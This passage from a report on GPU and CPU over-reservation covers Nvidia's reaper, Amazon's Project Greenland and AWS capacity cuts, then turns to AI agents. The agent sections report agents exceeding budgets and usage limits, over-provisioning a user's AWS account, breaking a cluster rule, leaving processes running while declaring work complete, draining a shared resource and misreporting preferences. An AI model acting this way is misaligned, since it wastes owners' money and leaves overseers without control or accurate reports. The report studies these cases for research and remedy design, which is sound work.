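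Nvidia then built several tools. The most forceful, called a reaper, ends jobs that have been idle too long and records how much capacity this recovers. Users can adjust its threshold if they expect their jobs to have long pauses. Another tool detects mistakes in a job's settings, such as a request for every GPU on a machine when the program uses only some of them. A third finds and cancels queued jobs that users no longer need. These had built up because the clusters end every job after a certain time, so users often submitted long chains of follow-on jobs in advance. Nvidia also showed researchers how much GPU time their jobs wasted and worked directly with the teams that wasted the most.

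Nvidia's waste fell from roughly 5.5% to about 1%. If these are shares of GPU time, the change frees the equivalent of 45 GPUs in a cluster of 1,000. The starting figure is plausible, because untouched GPUs accounted for about 3% to 4% of the time in the Perlmutter, Princeton and CloudBrain-I traces. Nvidia credits much of the improvement to letting people see their waste, which it says made them behave better. This may be right, but the company introduced many changes and had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

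The measure also misses most of the idle capacity in the traces. A researcher who runs a one-minute test every 50 minutes never counts as idle, and neither does a service that uses 5% of a GPU all day. Nvidia ranks jobs that use their GPUs inefficiently as a more common problem than jobs that don't use them at all.

Ending idle jobs works best on forgotten sessions, because their owners lose nothing. It works less well on users who hold a GPU because they fear the wait for another, since they still face that wait after losing it. These users may raise the threshold for their own jobs or run fake work, as some at the University of Florida did. Fake work would also make the measured waste look lower than it is. Nvidia's tool at least records the thresholds users choose, so its engineers could look into unusually high ones.

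### Central review at Amazon

In early 2024, some employees in Amazon's retail business waited months for GPUs, although its sister company AWS was one of the world's largest buyers of them. That July, Amazon started Project Greenland, a platform for managing the retail business's GPU supply. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics describes it, citing a Business Insider report based on leaked Amazon documents. The platform tracks GPU use by project, lets teams share idle servers, and lets Amazon take GPUs back for more urgent work. From 2025, teams had to request all GPUs through it.

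According to one of the leaked guidelines, GPUs are "too valuable to be given out on a first-come, first-served basis". Amazon instead ranks projects, partly by their expected financial benefit per GPU and partly by how complete their data are. A project also needs approval and a timeline for its expected benefits, and it must be ready to start. Amazon can recall GPUs from projects it has already approved if a more valuable use comes along.

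Idle GPUs are poor insurance against a later shortage if a reviewer can take them away, and they are the easiest to justify taking. In effect, Amazon applies the cost test to the whole business at once by comparing what a GPU is worth to its holder with what it is worth to the next project waiting for one. But recall also gives teams a new reason to make their GPUs look busy.

It is not clear that Greenland ended the shortage. According to the documents, the retail business was short more than 1,000 servers throughout the second half of 2024, after the project had begun. Each server has eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, so the shortage was more than 8,000 GPUs. The forecast in a December document was for only a slight improvement by early 2025. A spokesperson told Business Insider that these estimates were out of date and that Amazon had "ample GPU capacity". DatacenterDynamics credits Greenland with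 solving the problem, but the spokesperson said that AWS had anticipated the demand and added capacity, which would have shortened the queue even if teams had returned no idle GPUs.

Ranking by expected return also gives teams a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two projects each need 100 GPUs, and only 100 are available. The first would earn $4 million, or $40,000 per GPU, and its team reports this honestly. The second would earn $3 million, but its team forecasts $5 million and wins, so Amazon earns $1 million less than it could have. The second team could also get the same $50,000 per GPU with an honest $3 million forecast by claiming to need only 60 GPUs, then ask for the other 40 once the project is under way and expensive to stop.

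The rule is plainly not strategy-proof, because teams that exaggerate their forecasts the most gain at the expense of careful ones. If every team exaggerated by the same proportion, the order would stay the same. No evidence has emerged that teams did inflate their forecasts. Amazon could discourage exaggeration by checking each forecast against the result and discounting the next request from a team that missed its target. The timelines it demands would make this possible, but the benefits of AI projects are often hard to isolate. Amazon's own 2024 estimate credited its AI investments with $670 million in savings only "indirectly", which leaves a lot of room for argument over what any one project earned.

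Central review doesn't end disputes either. In 2025, Google set up a council of senior executives to divide computing capacity among its cloud business, AI research unit and consumer products. Noam Shazeer, a well-known researcher, still left in 2026, frustrated over access to computing power, according to The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch*.

The same August 2026 article describes a blunter approach at AWS. In May, managers told engineers to save capacity wherever they could, on ordinary CPU servers as well as those with AI chips. Teams received deadlines later in the year for reducing their use, and engineers began shutting down idle machines they had rented for software development so that AWS could offer the capacity to customers. The article attributes this to unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting and the plans. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks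 down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* and a Chinese account by 董, in *Agentic AI新趋势*, both repeat The Information's reporting, so they don't confirm it independently.

AWS disputes that anything has changed. It told The Information that it meets the "overwhelming majority" of the computing needs of its customers and its own staff, and that it has always worked with internal teams to use machines efficiently. It says it gives employees the same advice as customers, which is to turn off idle machines and choose smaller ones where they can. AWS recommends a smaller machine to any customer who uses less than 40% of a server's CPU and memory over four weeks. Both accounts could be true, because a deadline may make employees more likely to follow advice they already had.

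An instruction of this kind works well on machines that engineers have forgotten or no longer need, but less well on those they may need again. One engineer told The Information that getting a server now took a few days instead of a few hours. This raises *W*, so engineers have more reason to keep every machine they can justify, just as their managers ask them to give machines up. Outside customers face a similar choice, and switching providers may not help because, according to InfoQ, engineers reported shortages at other clouds too.

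A cloud company can easily see the value of a returned machine, because a customer may rent it at once. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in July 2026 that gains from managing its processors more efficiently were "quickly monetized". A university or research laboratory gets no such revenue from a returned GPU, so its managers may find it harder to insist that holders give idle ones back.

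### Which results to trust

The table puts the remedy with the best evidence first. Lending has two rows because Google and Runway measured different things.

| Remedy | Main result | Basis for it | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic sizing | Unused share of requested memory fell from 75% to 20% | 500 jobs before and after a switch, with similar findings for CPUs | CPUs and memory |
| Lending at Google | About 20% of work ran on reclaimed capacity | Operator's measurements, plus a four-week trial on one cluster | CPUs and memory |
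| Ending idle jobs | Waste fell from about 5.5% to 1% | Before and after several changes at once | GPUs |
| Lending at Runway | Utilization rose by more than 20 points | Before and after, with no starting figure | GPUs |
| Charging | "Limited effect" | Operator's judgment | CPUs and memory |
| Central review | No figure for capacity returned | Leaked documents and unnamed sources | GPUs and CPUs |

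Automatic sizing comes first because the same jobs had both less slack and fewer failures after it, although cutting slack normally increases failures. The jobs weren't a random sample, and something else may have changed in the same month, but it is hard to think of a coincidence that would remove nearly three-quarters of the slack.

Google's trial of reclamation has the best design because the engineers restored the old settings in the fourth and final week. If reclamation had improved only because the workload was different that month, the improvement should have continued through that week, but it didn't. However, the trial only compared cautious lending with bolder lending, so we can't tell from it what would have happened with no lending.

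The stronger evidence all concerns CPUs and memory, which Borg can take back in small amounts. The evidence on GPUs is weaker. Nvidia's waste figure is clearly defined but covers only a small part of idle capacity. Runway's gain may be much larger, but outsiders can't tell what it measures. A manager with a GPU cluster therefore has to rely partly on reasoning. Lending is the only one of the five that directly reduces the fear of not getting a GPU back, and Alibaba's experience with Standby supports the idea that holders will let go of some GPUs on those terms.

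A controlled comparison would not be very difficult. Google's engineers already introduce new versions of Autopilot one cluster at a time. An operator with a dozen clusters could introduce lending or a rule against idle jobs the same way, in random order, and use the clusters still waiting as the control group. The operator would need to record how long jobs wait, how much work borrowers lose, and how many GPUs are idle. Persuading the owners of the largest jobs to take part would be harder. In Google's 2019 records, the largest 1% of jobs used more than 99% of the computing resources, so a trial confined to small jobs would miss nearly all the capacity.

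## What the human cases suggest about AI agents that request computing power

AI agents now make some of the requests that operators have to ration, and Tom's Hardware links the 2026 processor shortage at AWS to their growing use. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program or renting a server, and reads the result before choosing the next, often without a person checking each step.

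No study found so far measures whether AI agents reserve more computing capacity than they need. The expectation that they do is an inference from how people behave under similar conditions. Some studies and incident reports from 2025 and 2026 measure closely related behavior, either the capacity that agents hold while waiting or the amounts that language models order under uncertainty.

### The conditions for over-reserving

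The three conditions that give a team good reason to hold spare GPUs can also apply to an agent, or to a group in which a lead agent divides a task among several subagents. None of these conditions depends on the holder's character.

| Condition | Team of people | Single agent | Unit of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running short is costly | Usually, through missed deadlines or failing services | If its training or instructions penalize a missed target | If one waiting subagent delays the whole task |
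| Others bear the cost of idle capacity | If GPUs are free or another department pays | Unless its owner makes the cost part of its score or instructions | Unless the lead agent limits what subagents may hold |
| Released capacity is slow to return | If the queue is long | If the queue is long | Slow from the cluster, fast from another subagent |

The second condition probably holds more often for agents than for people. An agent has no budget of its own, so an idle server affects its choices only if somebody tells it the price or deducts the cost from its score. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that AWS's billing data lags by up to 24 hours, so an agent may also learn the price too late to act on it.

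Whether the third condition holds depends on the cluster. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran machine-learning experiments on a university-style shared cluster, where queueing was often the longest part of an experiment. An agent on such a cluster has as much reason as a student to keep a GPU it already has.

An agent can have reason to hold idle GPUs even if it places no value on status, power or the GPUs themselves. Suppose it scores 100 points if it finishes a set of experiments by Friday and nothing if it doesn't. It has eight idle GPUs overnight, and there is a 2% chance that releasing them would make it miss the deadline. Keeping them for twelve hours raises its expected score by 2 points and carries no penalty, so an agent that picks the higher-scoring option will keep them. If its owner deducts 0.05 points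 for each idle GPU-hour, the agent would lose 4.8 points over the 96 GPU-hours, so it will release them.

In a unit of agents, safety margins can also multiply. If each subagent requests 20% more than it expects to need, and the lead agent adds 20% to the total, the unit requests 44% more than its subagents expect to need. The lead agent also has a reason to keep GPUs between subtasks, since it can pass them to the next subagent immediately but would have to queue for new ones.

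### Where agents differ from people

Agents should find it easier than people do to avoid holding computing power they don't need. Instead of guessing how much memory a program needs, as people often do, an agent can run it for a minute, read the counters and request what it used. It can save its work before every pause and release a GPU within seconds at any hour. It has no reason to leave a notebook open to avoid the hassle of shutting it down.

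However, an agent may not use these abilities unless someone asks it to. Agents can also file requests much faster than people can, so one mistaken request can become dozens before anyone looks at the bill. If developers reward agents only for task success, training gives them no reason to economize.

Language models also learn from text that people wrote, which presumably includes many configuration files with padded requests. An agent trained on such files may pad its own requests even with no incentive to do so. This is again an inference, since nobody seems to have compared agents' requests with those in their training data. Agents can also follow written guidance, such as ClawHub's *GPU Keepalive with KeepGPU*, a published agent skill for keeping idle GPUs reserved.

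A thousand copies of one model, given the same status page, may all reach the same conclusion at once because they differ from one another less than people do.

### Capacity that agents hold while they wait

The best measurements of idle capacity concern ordinary processors. *Held While Waiting* (Sreenivasa, 2026) recorded 3,549 steps taken by customer-service agents, many of them on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents. In a typical step, the agent waited 2.7 seconds for the language model's reply and then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. AgentCore reserves a separate virtual machine for each conversation, so 1,000 conversations take up 1,000 virtual machines for work that 2 to 15 processor cores could do.

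Many of these machines stay reserved after the conversation ends. The average conversation lasted 33 seconds, but AgentCore keeps the machine for another 15 minutes unless the customer's program closes the session. The number of machines held therefore rises by a factor of

(33 + 900) ÷ 33 ≈ 28

A default setting causes this, not a decision by any agent. The customer has little financial reason to change it, because AgentCore doesn't charge for processor time during waits and Sreenivasa puts the whole computing cost at a few percent of the language model bill. But every session, busy or idle, counts against the customer's quota. The figures overstate the physical waste, since AWS can pack many idle virtual machines onto one physical machine.

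Other measurements also show that agents' machines are mostly idle. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) examined the sandboxes, or isolated machines, in which agents run their tools, and found the CPUs idle more than 80% of the time and the memory more than 50%. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) used public cloud prices to estimate the costs of an application that ran scientific simulations in GPU sandboxes, and found that the sandboxes accounted for over 99% of the cost of a request. The paper attributes the high cost of such infrastructure to machines that sit idle while the agent works through its steps one at a time.

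Operators can recover much of this capacity without changing the agent. In a simulation by Sreenivasa, letting 64 conversations share a machine cut the number of machines by a factor of 59 and delayed 99% of replies by no more than 40 milliseconds. Sharing machines makes security harder, because agents run tools and sometimes code that a model chose, and separate machines keep one customer's agent away from another's data. Google saves a waiting session's memory and files and gives its place to another session. Williams and Nardini (2026), in *Agents are sessions, not requests*, say this cuts computing costs by up to 40%, although they work for Google, which sells the service.

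Some agents also leave programs running when they finish, which resembles forgetting to shut down a virtual machine more than hoarding. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that the coding agents Claude and Gemini left background processes behind, while Codex cleaned them up. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent responded to a request by starting two background programs with no end condition and declaring the setup complete. When the user asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, the agent listed wasted resources among the problems but left both programs running.

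### Agents with budgets and cloud accounts

The incident closest to human over-provisioning happened in May 2026. According to InfoQ, a user gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent rented five servers with 48 virtual CPUs each, along with other equipment, to scan at high speed "with redundancy and fail-over capacity". It then applied its setup file several times and duplicated everything. The owner noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531. AWS later reduced the charge to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month would have been enough.

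The agent had a deadline and was using someone else's card, which are two of the conditions. But a bad estimate of the work would explain the five servers equally well, and the duplicates look like an ordinary bug. Nothing suggests that the agent kept servers in case it couldn't get them back later.

Limits don't always stop agents either. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reports that one of ten coding agents reached its usage limit and kept running, which cost the owner about $453 in a day. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogs 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets, but it can't give a failure rate because nobody reports the agents that stayed within budget. The paper also tests budget software and shows one cause of overruns. If the software can measure a request's cost only after the request finishes, it can refuse the next request but not the one that crosses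 the limit.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes a milder case. Its research agent used one GPU per job in the small experiments and two, the limit for its account, in the large ones. The agent was told not to train models on the cluster's login machines. It broke this rule once, and the researchers then installed a script that blocked such attempts. Nothing in the paper indicates that the agent held GPUs it didn't need, but with a limit of two it had little opportunity to do so.

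### How models order when supplies are uncertain

Agents that over-reserve as insurance should hold less when idle capacity becomes more expensive. Laboratory versions of the newsvendor problem test this with goods instead of GPUs. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three language models a product that sells for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be anything from 1 to 300 units. The best order is 225 units in the condition where each unit cost 3 francs, and 75 units in the condition where each cost 9.

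GPT-4 ordered 182 units on average at the low cost and 175 at the high one. People in the original human experiment ordered 177 and 134, so they also adjusted too little, but their adjustment was about six times as large as GPT-4's. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested six models on the same problem, including GPT-4, and found that their orders differed by only about 3 to 26 units between the two costs. If agents requested GPUs this way, charging them for idle capacity would hardly change how much they hold.

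These models are old. Also, raising the cost in the experiment from 3 to 9 francs makes a surplus unit more expensive but cuts the profit lost on each missing unit from 9 francs to 3, so the results cannot show whether a model fails to account for the cost of surplus, the cost of shortage or both.

When surplus is expensive, current models make a different mistake and buy too little. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) put models in charge of buying for a simulated produce wholesaler for 90 days and graded them on profit. All nine models in the detailed analysis, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, bought 5% to 42% less than a simple fixed rule would have. In 107 of 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Runs with smaller purchases tended to earn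 less.

The simulated buyer's tendency to order too few tomatoes is evidence against the idea that agents naturally take more than they need. The buyer pays for every crate at once, but it doesn't see customers who find an empty shelf, and restaurants cut their orders only weeks after a missed delivery. On many GPU clusters, by contrast, a shortage stops the agent's work immediately, while somebody else pays for idle GPUs. If models give too much weight to the consequences they see first, the same tendency could make them buy too few tomatoes and reserve too many GPUs. This is a conjecture, but it is easy to test.

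*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for it. Four copies of one model shared a store of electricity that refilled over time, and each had instructions to keep its own service running. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to protect the store. The copies preserved it when total demand was no greater than its fastest refill rate. When demand was 1.2 times that rate, copies from all three model families tested drained the store, which reduced their own supply later.

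The agents did not need to be greedy for this to happen. In the first twelve rounds, they requested an average of 1.21 times the store's fastest refilling rate, which was almost exactly what they needed, although the average ranged from 1.04 to 1.48 across families. Most of the harm thus seems to have come from a lack of restraint rather than padded requests. In the study's calculations, even agents that cared only about their own service would have preserved the store if they gave enough weight to later rounds. A GPU cluster differs from the store because using every GPU today does not reduce the number available tomorrow.

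### When many agents share capacity

Capacity can go unused even when no agent holds it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job and a choice of two simulated servers. Server B could finish two jobs per round. Server A was down for two rounds and could then finish six per round, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed A as unavailable.

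In one test, the agents had seen only server B in use. With the basic instructions, none of them tried server A after it recovered. Adding a 69-word explanation of how the server might recover and a more detailed status report raised the share that tried it to 58% for GPT-6 Luna and 99% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Nine remaining agents were then shown that a job had succeeded on server A. With the explanation, all nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 chose server A in all 24 trials, so six of the nine jobs finished and server B stood idle. Any one agent that chose server B instead would have been certain to finish its job, compared with a six-in-nine chance on server A.

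All five models in the study left some capacity unused after learning of the success. Giving each agent a different number, without saying what to do with it, spread the requests of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite more evenly and increased the number of finished jobs. The experiment measures which server agents choose, and they could not reserve one. But it supports the concern about identical copies, since good information led them all to choose the same server.

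Agents can also misreport their preferences when a rule rewards it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested the Boston mechanism, a rule once used to assign children to schools, which gives an advantage to applicants who rank a safe choice first. Agents that misreported often got a better match, at the expense of others. Some agents also misreported under another rule, though few of them gained by it. If an allocation rule encourages people to exaggerate or fake their use, agents may well do the same.

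Hard limits seem to help when agents order too much. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory order from one another with delays. Agents that ran out of stock sometimes placed huge orders, which led to larger orders further up the chain. Giving each agent a fixed budget cut total costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen-3 4B, which already ordered sensibly. Training agents on the costs of the whole chain made them even more reliable, but operators can set budgets even for models they can't train.

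### An experiment that would measure over-reservation

A direct test would give an agent a batch of jobs whose hourly GPU needs have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. The agent has a quota of 120 GPUs and chooses its reservation before each hour. Its instructions state how many points it loses for each GPU-hour it needs but doesn't have, and how many for each GPU-hour it reserves but doesn't use. Only these two penalties change over the course of the test.

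| Points lost per missing GPU-hour | Points lost per idle GPU-hour | Reservation with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 86 |
| 9 | 9 | 60 |
| 81 | 1 | 105 |
| 81 | 9 | 86 |

Over-reservation is the amount by which the agent's average reservation exceeds the number in the last column. That number is 86 in both the top and bottom rows because the ratio of the penalty to the price of idle GPUs is 9 to 1 in both. An agent that reserves more in the bottom row than in the top is reacting to the size of the penalty and neglecting the price of idle GPUs. That price should never be zero in this test, because reserving all 120 GPUs would then give the best score, and an agent that did so would only be following its incentives.

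The researchers would have to repeat each row many times. Long and colleagues found that total costs in the Beer Game could vary by half their average between identical runs. If reservations varied between runs with a standard deviation of 15 GPUs, 30 runs per row would give an average accurate to about 3 GPUs, precise enough to detect a gap of 26 GPUs.

A further version could include the return test, in which the agent finishes a job early and may release its GPUs. If it does, it can get them back after one minute in half of the runs and after two hours in the other half. Researchers can repeat the same situation with the same agent and change only the waiting time, which is hardly possible with people. If the agent releases the GPUs only when it can get them back quickly, it is holding them as protection. If it keeps them in both cases, it may never consider releasing them, and adding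 one line to its instructions might be enough to change that.

The results would also help researchers choose a remedy. Agents whose reservations follow the table would respond to a charge for idle capacity. Agents that hardly react to either number, as the older models did in the newsvendor experiments, would need a cap or software that sets the reservation size for them. If agents reserved too much even at the high price, the researchers could tell half of them exactly how many GPUs the next hour requires. Uncertainty about demand could not explain any surplus that remained in that half, so a habit learned from human examples would become a more likely cause.
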